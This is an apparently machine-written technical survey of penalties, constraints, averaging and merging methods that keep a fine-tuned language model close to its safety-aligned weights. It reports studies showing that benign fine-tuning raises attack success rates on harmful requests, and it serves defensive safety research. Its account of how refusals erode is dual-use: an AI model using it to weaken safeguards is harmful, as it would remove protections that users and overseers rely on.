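# Penalties that keep a fine-tuned language model close to its safety-aligned original

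## Why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, and what a penalty can do about it

A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained to follow instructions but decline harmful ones. Companies and researchers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on their own examples to make it better at one job, such as solving maths problems or writing code. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers do not know that they are deploying a less safe model. One family of remedies leaves the data unchanged and adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the safety-trained original.

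### How a model learns to refuse, and why the next round of training ignores it

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The pretrained model has learned harmful knowledge along with everything else and has no particular tendency to withhold it. Alignment trains the model to withhold it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual practice, in which developers train the model first on written demonstrations of good answers and then on human preferences, so that the answers people prefer become more probable than the ones they reject. The result is the aligned model, and θ0 denotes its weights.

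Standard fine-tuning (SFT) starts at θ0 and minimises

L_task(θ) = − average of log π_θ(y | x) over the pairs (x, y) in the task data

Here x is a prompt, y is its answer in the training data, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to y. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each training step adjusts the weights to make those tokens slightly more probable.

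That average covers only prompts from the task data. If the data contain only maths problems, two models that give the supplied solutions the same probability have the same loss, even if one refuses to explain how to rob a bank and the other explains it. The same weights produce the maths answers and the refusals, so a training step that improves the maths can also change the refusals. Fine-tuning starts from the original model, but no term in the loss pulls the model back towards it.

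### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this side effect is large enough to matter. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over ordinary instruction-following datasets, Alpaca (about 50,000 machine-written examples) and Dolly (about 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees). They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Before training, they removed 1,902 examples that touched on safety from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a user who had taken no precautions.

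They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model did exactly what the user asked. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
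| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

One hundred openly harmful examples raised the same two models' harmfulness rates to 91.8% and 80.0%, so harmless data does much less damage, but still a meaningful amount. In every benign run, safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Longer training did not steadily increase the harmfulness rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on Alpaca fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting had made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones, in which case the lower rate does not indicate recovered safety. Larger learning rates and smaller batches raised the harmfulness rates, an early hint that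 optimiser settings account for part of the damage.

### Counting refusals

Most later work reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing:

ASR(θ) = (number of harmful requests whose reply the judge marks unsafe) / (number of harmful requests)

A lower attack success rate (ASR) means a safer model. The word "attack" comes from research on deliberate misuse, though in the benign setting there may be no attacker. The task score measures how well the model does the job it was fine-tuned for, such as the share of maths problems it solves. Both numbers are necessary because a penalty strong enough to stop all learning would also keep the ASR low.

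The measured rate of harmful replies depends on how they are judged. The cheaper method is keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as compliance. The alternative is to have another language model read the request and the reply. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca, keyword matching flagged 44.55% of replies as harmful, while the GPT-4 judge gave 31.8% its top harmfulness score. Keyword matching makes errors in both directions. When asked for a forum post selling a "secret" betting strategy, one fine-tuned model wrote a post about responsible gambling, which was flagged as harmful because it contained no apology. Another reply gave instructions for taking down a website but counted as a refusal because it ended by calling this illegal and unethical, and both words were on the list. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists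 soft refusals and partial help as other cases that fixed rules handle badly.

Model judges are better, but their results depend on the judge and its instructions. The GPT-4 judge agreed well with human raters once Qi and colleagues reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful, with a Cohen's κ of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), two sets of judging instructions gave κ of 0.81 and 0.48 against human labels for replies to harmless requests, because one set counted vague or indirect help as compliance and the other was stricter. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges agreed with one another at a Fleiss' κ (the version for several raters) of only 0.23 before the contested cases were filtered out.

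Attack success rates (ASRs) are best compared within a single study, because they can differ widely between studies even for the same model and dataset. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 random Dolly examples and measured a rise in ASR from 3.2% to 9.8%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on 1,600 Dolly examples with a learning rate ten times higher, and measured a final ASR between 34% and 59%. The two studies also used different test requests, so the gap has several possible causes.

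### Is it forgetting?

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. One was a tension between being helpful and being harmless. The other was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when training on a new one overwrites the weights the old skill used. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) formalized the forgetting explanation. They treated safety alignment as the first task and the user's data as the second. The aim is to learn the second task while keeping the loss on the safety data about where it was at θ0. This framing is useful because research on continual learning, which studies how to train one network on a series of tasks, had already developed penalties against forgetting.

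Fine-tuned models that comply with harmful requests behave as if they have forgotten their safety training, but the best evidence so far is that they can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a request is harmful from the internal activations of eight aligned chat models. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 benign fine-tunes of those models. At the last token of the request, the probes kept 97% to 113% of their original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. A few tokens later, at the last position before the reply begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% in fine-tunes that had weakened refusal, against 87% in those that had not. The result at the last request token was weaker for requests from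 unfamiliar sources, with a median of 84% of the separation kept. Probes also can't establish whether the model uses the information they detect.

Guo and colleagues used different methods and reached a similar view, that benign fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing it. In their experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise an aligned model's ASR from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the ASR by 50% without changing the weights. If they are right, fine-tuning does little damage to the model's recognition of harm, so a penalty has to preserve the step from recognition to refusal and not only the recognition.

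Not all harmless data does this. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their seven main models with small add-on updates, Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs and Dolly in 18 of 21. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, did so in only one model. Alssum and colleagues, however, measured an ASR of 66.0% after standard fine-tuning on GSM8K. They had aligned Llama-2-7B themselves with 10,000 safety examples, and they trained for about 3,000 steps, compared with 200 for Cao and colleagues. Weaker initial alignment and fifteen times as many steps would plausibly explain the difference, though nobody has varied the two separately on these models.

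### LoRA

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take one weight matrix W0 of the model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin matrices instead, B (d by r) and A (r by k), whose product forms the update:

W = W0 + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and α is a fixed scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins at the aligned model, and the scaled product BA is always the difference between the current weights and the aligned model's. This makes LoRA convenient for penalties, since the change they are meant to keep small is already stored separately.

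LoRA does not preserve safety by itself, because it limits the rank of the change to the weights but not its size. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 had a harmfulness rate of 25.2% after training on Alpaca with LoRA and 16.1% after full fine-tuning, though each method used its own recommended settings. Cao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made newer models more harmful than LoRA did.

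### The penalised loss

The methods in this family all minimise some version of

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ0)

D measures distance from the anchor, a fixed reference provided by the aligned model, and λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, this is standard fine-tuning. As λ grows, the best solution moves closer to the aligned model, which refuses harmful requests well but has not learned the new task. In between, training settles where any further reduction in task loss would increase the penalty by the same amount.

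D can compare the two models' weights, their outputs (the probabilities they give to the next token), or their activations (the vectors they compute on the way to those outputs). Comparing weights requires only a copy of θ0, but weights are an indirect measure of behaviour because some large changes barely affect what the model writes, while some small ones may undo a refusal. Outputs and activations are closer to behaviour, but comparing them takes more computation because the aligned model has to process the same text, during training or beforehand.

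A distance between outputs or activations also has to be measured on some set of inputs. The developer always has the task prompts, but two models that agree on maths problems may still differ on a request for malware. Harmful prompts test behaviour on such requests directly, provided the developer has a good collection of them. Finally, the developer must choose whether D weights every parameter, layer or token position equally or gives more weight to those that seem to matter for safety.

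Three penalties that Alssum and colleagues borrowed from continual learning show how differently these decisions can fall. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) compares weights:

(λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ0,i)²

where F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the model's predictions on the safety task change with weight i. Their version of learning without forgetting (LwF) compares the last layer of activations, h, on the user's own prompts:

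λ · average over task prompts of ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ0(x)‖²

Dark experience replay (DER) compares logits, the raw scores f behind the output probabilities, on stored safety prompts:

λ · average over safety prompts of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ0(x)‖²

A squared-distance penalty of this kind has no effect on the first training step, because both the distance and its slope are zero when θ = θ0. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) notes the same property in a related objective and warns that early steps can break alignment before the extra term takes effect. Its remedy is to raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

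### Constraints, freezing and replay

A penalty still allows fine-tuning to move the model far from the original if the task loss falls by more than the penalty rises. A hard constraint instead limits the distance, by minimising L_task(θ) subject to D(θ, θ0) ≤ ε. The two methods are closely related, because for a given limit ε there is normally some penalty weight λ for which the constrained solution is also a stationary point of the penalised loss. That λ depends on the data and isn't known in advance, so in practice developers try several values and measure safety at each.

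*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) criticizes ordinary penalties and many constraints for controlling an average. Suppose we want to limit how far the log-probability of the correct refusal has dropped since θ0. If 95 prompts out of 100 are unaffected and the other five drop by 2 each, the average drop is only 0.1, but the refusal has become about seven times less likely on those five. The paper's method instead caps the share of safety examples that degrade by more than a set amount. At each step, it checks whether the ordinary update would move the model towards breaching the cap too quickly, and corrects the update only if it would. The cap is guaranteed to hold only when the calculations are exact. Real training estimates these quantities from small batches and can exceed the cap.

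Another difficulty with constraints is choosing what to constrain. Bach and colleagues describe the ideal as staying inside a "safety basin", a region of weights around the aligned model with sharp edges, beyond which refusals collapse. Checking whether a model is still inside means testing its safety under many random changes to its weights, which takes a lot of compute and provides no gradient for training. Distance from θ0 takes little compute to measure, but it only roughly approximates the basin.

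Freezing holds chosen weights at their values in θ0 and trains the rest. This is equivalent to an infinitely strong penalty on the frozen weights and no penalty on the others, so it depends heavily on choosing the right weights to freeze. Even with the right choice, the frozen weights receive altered inputs from the layers that changed. LoRA's frozen W0 doesn't give the same protection, because LoRA adds a trained update to it.

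Replay mixes stored safety examples, typically harmful requests paired with refusals, into the new training data. It needs no copy of the aligned model, since the examples specify the behaviour to keep. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the aligned model's 5.5%. DER combines replay with a penalty by replaying safety prompts and training towards the aligned model's own scores on them. Later studies often compare penalties directly with replay. A plain weight penalty is more practical than replay or DER in one respect, because anyone who downloads an open model has θ0, whereas the data used to train it to refuse usually stay with the developer.

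## Penalising distance from the aligned weights equally in every parameter

The simplest choice for D is the squared distance between the current weights and the aligned ones, which gives the loss

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ0‖²

‖θ − θ0‖² is the sum of (θ_i − θ0,i)² over every weight in the model. Moving any weight 0.01 from its original value adds the same amount to the penalty, so a developer can use it without knowing which weights matter for refusals. The penalty makes most sense if drift in general damages safety, and there is some evidence that it does. When Guo and colleagues avoided harmless training examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, the attack success rate in one comparison fell only from 83.0% to 54.2%.

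With learning rate γ, one step of gradient descent on this loss is

θ ← θ − γ · ∇L_task(θ) − γλ · (θ − θ0)

The last term removes a fraction γλ of the accumulated change, so the pull on each weight is proportional to how far it has moved.

### L2-SP and ordinary weight decay

Statisticians have long shrunk estimates towards a chosen reference value. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to fine-tuned image classifiers. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), pulls the weights towards their starting values θ0. They proposed it as a replacement for weight decay, then the standard penalty, which adds (λ/2) · ‖θ‖² to the loss and so pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay limits overfitting in a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it pulls the model away from θ0 from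 the first step.

The difference was large in practice. Li and colleagues took image-recognition networks trained on a big dataset, fine-tuned them on a smaller one, and measured how much accuracy the networks had lost on the original dataset.

| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, weight decay | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
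| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP improved performance on the new task as well as protecting the old one. The new datasets had at most 100 training images per class, and features learned on the old data were useful for the new, so staying close to the starting weights prevented overfitting. The benefit on the object task shrank from 2.0 points to 1.1 when the training data doubled. A language model's refusals don't help it solve maths problems, so we shouldn't expect keeping them to improve its maths. The reduced forgetting matters more for safety than the gain on the new task.

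Li and colleagues also worked out where the penalised model ends up, under the simplifying assumption that the task loss is a quadratic bowl with its minimum at θ*. Along each principal axis of the bowl, with curvature h, the solution is

θ = [h/(h + λ)] · θ* + [λ/(h + λ)] · θ0

This is a weighted average of the task optimum and the starting point. The model moves most of the way to θ* where the task loss curves steeply (large h) and stays near θ0 where the task loss is nearly flat. The formula omits the curvature of the safety loss, so the penalty will allow a large and dangerous change if that change lowers the task loss enough.

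### Weight decay under LoRA

Ordinary weight decay pulls a LoRA model back towards its aligned weights, whereas it pulls a fully fine-tuned model away from them. This is because LoRA trains only the matrices A and B, so the decay acts only on those. *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (2025) writes the model after t steps as θ0 + B_t A_t, where θ0 is the aligned weights, so shrinking A and B towards zero moves the model back towards θ0.

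Weight decay on LoRA's matrices B and A differs slightly from L2-SP. Many pairs of matrices have the same product BA, and the smallest weight-decay penalty among them is proportional to the sum of BA's singular values, whereas L2-SP penalises the sum of the squared singular values. Weight decay therefore favours updates of even lower rank. A developer who wants L2-SP itself under LoRA can compute ‖BA‖² efficiently as the trace of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), a product of two r by r matrices.

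A LoRA baseline that a paper calls unpenalised may still be pulled towards the original weights, because AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, applies a weight decay of 0.01 by default in PyTorch. This pull is weak, even at much larger values. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) tests weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and usually about 500 steps. At 0.5, the decay multiplies A and B by 0.99995 at each step, which shrinks an early contribution to BA by about 5% over 500 steps.

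An effect this small should barely change safety, and weight decay showed no consistent benefit in Farn and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues. With weight decay, ASR fell from 38.9% to 32.2% after medical training and from 11.7% to 8.1% after code training, but rose from 12.4% to 30.7% after reasoning training. A 5% shrinkage can hardly cause an 18-point rise, so most of the rise probably comes from other differences between the selected models, such as when training stopped.

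If a developer adds the L2-SP penalty to the loss and trains with Adam, the optimiser divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, which weakens the pull towards θ0 on weights with large task gradients. The penalty and the task loss still balance at the same point, but a short run may stop well before reaching it.

### A two-weight example

A model with only two weights is enough to show what an equal penalty does well and badly. Let θ1 and θ2 be the changes since alignment, so that the aligned model is at (0, 0). Suppose the two losses are

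task loss = ½ · [(θ1 − 1)² + (θ2 − 1)²]

safety loss = ½ · [10 · θ1² + 0.1 · θ2²]

Moving either weight to 1 helps the task equally, but safety is a hundred times more sensitive to the first weight than to the second. At the start, the task loss is 1 and the safety loss is 0. Standard fine-tuning moves the weights to (1, 1), where the task loss is 0 and the safety loss is 5.05.

Now add the penalty (λ/2) · (θ1² + θ2²). Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

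(θi − 1) + λθi = 0, so θi = 1/(1 + λ)

Both weights move by the same amount because the task loss has the same curvature in both and the penalty applies equally to both. Substituting that amount into the two losses gives a task loss of [λ/(1 + λ)]² and a safety loss of 5.05/(1 + λ)².

| λ | θ1 = θ2 | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 5.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 2.244 |
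| 1.825 | 0.354 | 0.417 | 0.633 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.694 | 0.140 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 removes more than half of the safety loss and adds only 0.111 to the task loss. Beyond that, each further reduction in safety loss requires a larger increase in task loss. At λ = 1.825, the first weight causes 0.627 of the 0.633 safety loss, but the penalty restrains the second weight just as strongly, which worsens task performance and barely improves safety. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to avoid this by penalising changes to the sensitive weights more.

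### What a limit on distance guarantees

Real models have billions of weights, and nobody knows their safety loss in closed form. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved results that don't require one. They minimise the task loss subject to ‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ ε, which keeps the weights θ within a distance ε of the aligned weights θ0. They measure safety by a gap G_s, the model's average loss on the original alignment data minus the lowest loss any model could reach on it. The capability gap G_f is the same quantity for the task data.

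The safety result assumes that the loss on the alignment data is not too steep near θ0. Within the radius, it must change by at most L_s times the distance moved. Then

G_s(θ) ≤ G_s(θ0) + L_s · ε

The bound holds because the gap after fine-tuning equals the gap before it plus the change in loss, which the assumption limits to L_s · ε. The value of the bound depends on L_s, the local sensitivity, which differs between models and may grow with the radius.

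The capability result assumes that the task loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate L_f near θ0. If g is the gradient of the task loss at θ0, then

G_f(θ) ≤ G_f(θ0) − ‖g‖²/(2L_f)

To prove this, Chen and colleagues compare the constrained solution with a single gradient step of length ‖g‖/L_f from θ0. The solution is the best model within the radius, so it does at least as well as that step if the step fits inside the radius. This condition appears in the proof but not in the theorem. For a smaller radius, the same argument with a step of length ε guarantees an improvement of ε‖g‖ − L_f · ε²/2, which approaches zero as ε does.

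The two-weight example shows how tight these bounds are. At λ = 1.825 the model is 0.50 from the aligned weights. Moving that far along the first weight alone would give a safety loss of 1.25, and along the second alone only 0.0125. The safety bound covers the worst direction, so it permits 1.25, about twice the actual 0.633. On the task side, ‖g‖ is √2 and L_f is 1, so the small-radius formula guarantees an improvement of 0.583, which is exactly the fall from 1 to 0.417. Without its condition, the theorem would give an improvement of 1, a perfect task score that no model within this radius can reach.

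These results put upper limits on how bad safety and capability can get. A model could do far better than the limits on both, so despite the paper's title, the results do not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues compared the distance limit with a constraint on safety data. The constraint, which is similar to replay, adds λ times the model's loss on a substitute safety dataset to the task loss. If the model is flexible enough to learn both datasets, the safety gap shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, apart from terms that grow with the mismatch between the substitute data and the original alignment data. The bound on lost capability includes only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data, and depends on how much their answers differ. If no prompts overlap, the bound is zero. A distance limit also restricts harmless changes, so it has no equivalent way to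 avoid losing capability.

Their experimental results are consistent with this. They first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and treated the result as the aligned model. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on other instruction, code-editing and reasoning datasets, using a squared-distance penalty to keep the weights close to those of the aligned model. A stronger penalty gave a lower loss on Orca for every task dataset. It also restricted task learning more than the safety-data constraint did, leaving a larger capability gap.

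This experiment measures "safety" as loss on Orca, which covers tasks such as summarising and reasoning. It therefore tests whether a model retains its earlier training, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The data constraint may also have had an unusual advantage, because in the study's other trade-off experiments its safety data was Orca itself, the original alignment data, which developers rarely have.

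### The safety basin

The bound L_s · ε suggests that safety may decline in proportion to distance, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a different relationship in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four aligned chat models, including Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in random directions. They scaled the change in each layer to that layer's norm, so a setting of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its norm. They then counted how many of 80 harmful requests the altered model complied with.

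The ASR hardly changed close to the aligned weights but rose abruptly past a certain distance. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin, a term Bach and colleagues later adopted. General ability, measured on multiple-choice questions in maths, history and policy, was highest at the aligned weights and declined gradually with distance. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) saw a similar contrast when they added random noise to Llama-2-7B-Chat. At one noise level, the model had lost its safety while its general performance was still falling slowly.

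The basin adds a threshold to the bound. Inside the basin, L_s is close to zero for ASR, so tightening the penalty further reduces task learning and adds almost no safety. If the radius extends past the edge, L_s becomes very large and the bound guarantees little. If this picture is right, the developer should choose the smallest λ that keeps the model inside the basin. Bach and colleagues also conclude that one large training step can take a model over the edge where many small ones might not. But enough small steps in one direction will cross the same edge, so they help only if they partly cancel or training stops in time.

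The sharp change in attack success rate (ASR) may come partly from how it was measured. Peng and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next token. As the weights move away from the aligned model, the probability of a refusal can fall smoothly without changing the reply, until compliance becomes more likely and the reply switches. A penalty based on log-probabilities could respond to this decline before the ASR changes.

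The width of the basin in random directions is also a poor guide to how far a developer can safely fine-tune. Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, and in a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular harmful one. *AsFT* (2025) found the basin much narrower in some directions than in others. Peng and colleagues followed real fine-tuning runs and saw them leave the basin, but those runs used harmful data. The basin is a plausible account of benign fine-tuning too, but so far there is little measurement to support it.

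### Lisa's moving anchor

A distance penalty's reference point can change during training instead of staying at θ0. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The method alternates between training on safety data and training on the customer's data, by default for 100 steps and 900 steps respectively. With so few safety steps, the model drifted far during each stretch of customer training and became less safe.

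Lisa limits this drift with a proximal term, which is a squared-distance penalty anchored to a recent checkpoint. If w_t is the model at the start of a cycle, the two stages are

safety stage: minimise L_safety(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_t‖², reaching w̃

task stage: minimise L_task(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w̃‖², reaching w_(t+1)

Here ρ plays the role of λ. At each switch, the anchor moves to the model's current weights, so the proximal term does not prevent a slow drift away from θ0 over many cycles. The safety data has to do that, and it also determines which behaviour to keep. The proximal term stops either stage from undoing the other's changes before the next switch.

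Huang and colleagues prove that the alternation converges if ρ is larger than the smoothness constant of the losses and some technical conditions hold. They also tested the proximal term without safety data, a setup closer to plain L2-SP. On clean data, this reduced the share of harmful replies only from 34.6% to 31.4% and lowered task accuracy by about seven points. Lisa took only 8.3% longer than standard fine-tuning and used about 3 GB more memory, mostly to store the checkpoint.

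### Taking fewer and smaller steps

How far the weights move also depends on ordinary training settings. Adam changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives an approximate upper limit on the total change. With 15,000 examples, a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002, one pass takes about 940 steps, and no weight can move much further than 0.019. With a batch size of 128, one pass takes about 117 steps and the limit falls to 0.0023. Larger batches also average out more of the noise in each gradient, so less of the movement is random.

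Stopping fine-tuning early can have almost the same effect as a penalty. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches θi = 1 − 0.9^t after t steps. After four steps, both weights are at 0.344, close to the 0.354 that a penalty with λ = 1.825 gives.

Kim and colleagues tested how much of the reported safety damage comes from training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, which imitates a larger batch by adding up gradients over several small batches before each step. They added extra passes over the data to compensate for slower learning. The best settings cut the attack success rate (ASR), measured by keyword matching, from 15.96% to 4.62%, while gradient clipping, which caps the size of each step, cut it to 9.62%. Across their fine-tuned models, greater distance from the original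 weights correlated with higher ASR, which supports limiting that distance.

LoRA gave 3.72%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to smaller weight changes. Qi and colleagues found the opposite in their Alpaca runs, and different training settings could plausibly explain the disagreement.

Training on 15,000 examples from Orca gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.0%, so the choice of data, as well as careful settings, can keep a model safe during benign fine-tuning.

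Kim and colleagues then compared their approach with methods from continual learning. The table includes a moving average of the weights and A-GEM, which adjusts each task gradient so that the step should not increase the loss on stored safety examples. MT-Bench grades answers to general conversation questions from 1 to 10.

| Method | Uses safety data | Dolly: MT-Bench | Dolly: ASR | Alpaca: MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR |
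|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | no | 4.46 | 15.96% | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| L2 penalty | no | 3.81 | 14.42% | 4.13 | 18.46% |
| Replay | yes | 4.30 | 4.81% | 4.97 | 9.81% |
| A-GEM | yes | 3.81 | 0.58% | 4.16 | 2.31% |
| Best training settings | no | 4.89 | 4.62% | 4.67 | 8.08% |
| Moving average | no | 4.33 | 2.70% | 5.38 | 3.08% |

The L2 penalty lowered the MT-Bench score on both datasets and did almost nothing for safety. This is strange, because a strong enough pull towards θ0 must eventually restore the aligned model's refusals. Kim and colleagues describe the penalty only as one on large parameter updates and report a single setting. A badly chosen λ would explain the result, and so would a penalty that in practice pulled towards zero rather than θ0. With only one setting reported, the comparison can't show how the penalty performs at other strengths.

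MT-Bench measures general instruction-following, which the aligned model could already do, so a method that prevented most learning from Dolly might still score well. The paper also reports two MT-Bench scores for the same standard run on Dolly, with the same 15.96% ASR: 3.88 in one table and 4.46 in others. That difference of 0.58 is larger than most of the gaps between the better methods.

### Averaging the weights during training

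The moving average in Kim and colleagues' table is a second copy of the weights, updated after every training step by

θ_EMA,t = η · θ_EMA,t−1 + (1 − η) · θ_t

EMA stands for exponential moving average. The copy starts at θ0, and η sets how much of the old average it keeps. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives

θ_EMA,t = η^t · θ0 + (1 − η) · [θ_t + η · θ_(t−1) + … + η^(t−1) · θ_1]

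The coefficients add up to one, and the aligned weights keep a share of η^t after t steps, so how strongly the average is anchored to them depends on both η and the length of training. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) recommends updating the average at every step with η = 0.9999. If η stays constant at that value, θ0 still has 90% of the weight after 1,000 steps. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, treat this lag as a defect because old weights hold back learning, and they propose a correction that removes it. The lag could be useful for safety, however, because it keeps the averaged model close to the aligned weights.

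Kim and colleagues used far smaller values of η, given as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. At 0.25, the aligned weights' share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps, and the average trails the current weights by about a third of a step. If η were instead the share given to the new weights, the same value would bring the aligned weights' share below one in a million after 50 steps. Under either reading, the aligned weights have almost no influence on the average by the end of a run of hundreds of steps.

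Yet the reported effect is large and depends strongly on η. With η = 0.01, when the average should be almost identical to the current model, ASR fell from 15.96% to 10.19%. It was 2.70% at 0.25 and 0.0% at 0.4, where MT-Bench also dropped to 3.29. Updating the average every fifth step instead of every step raised ASR to 12.12%. The printed formula can't produce these differences by keeping weight on θ0, so either the implementation differs from the formula or the benefit has another cause.

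The improvement also appeared in other models. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the averaged Qwen2.5-3B model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.08%, compared with 63.46% after standard fine-tuning. The reduction was much smaller on WildJailbreak, whose prompts try to trick the model into complying, where Qwen's ASR fell from 83.10% to 70.55%.

### Merging back towards the aligned weights

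A developer can also fine-tune with no penalty at all and reduce the distance afterwards. Farn and colleagues do this with a straight average of the aligned and fine-tuned weights:

θ_merged = (1 − m) · θ0 + m · θ_tuned

Setting m = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and m = 0 gives the aligned one. Under LoRA, merging multiplies the update BA by m, so trying many values of m takes very little compute, whereas each new λ requires another training run.

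In the two-weight example, merging with m = 0.354 gives the same model as λ = 1.825, because both methods stay on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two methods generally give different models, because merging shrinks every part of the change by the same proportion, while the L2 penalty keeps more of the change where the task loss is steep. If training finds the true optimum, the penalised model has the lowest task loss of any model at its distance from θ0, so a merged model at that distance can at best equal it. However, merging avoids the need to choose λ in advance and to train long enough for the penalty to take effect.

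Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use, with three random seeds for each combination of model and task. They tried m from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value with the best task score on held-out data. Here are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with ASR on HEx-PHI measured with a safety classifier.

| Task | Task score: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged | ASR: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged |
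|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medical dialogue | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.927 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

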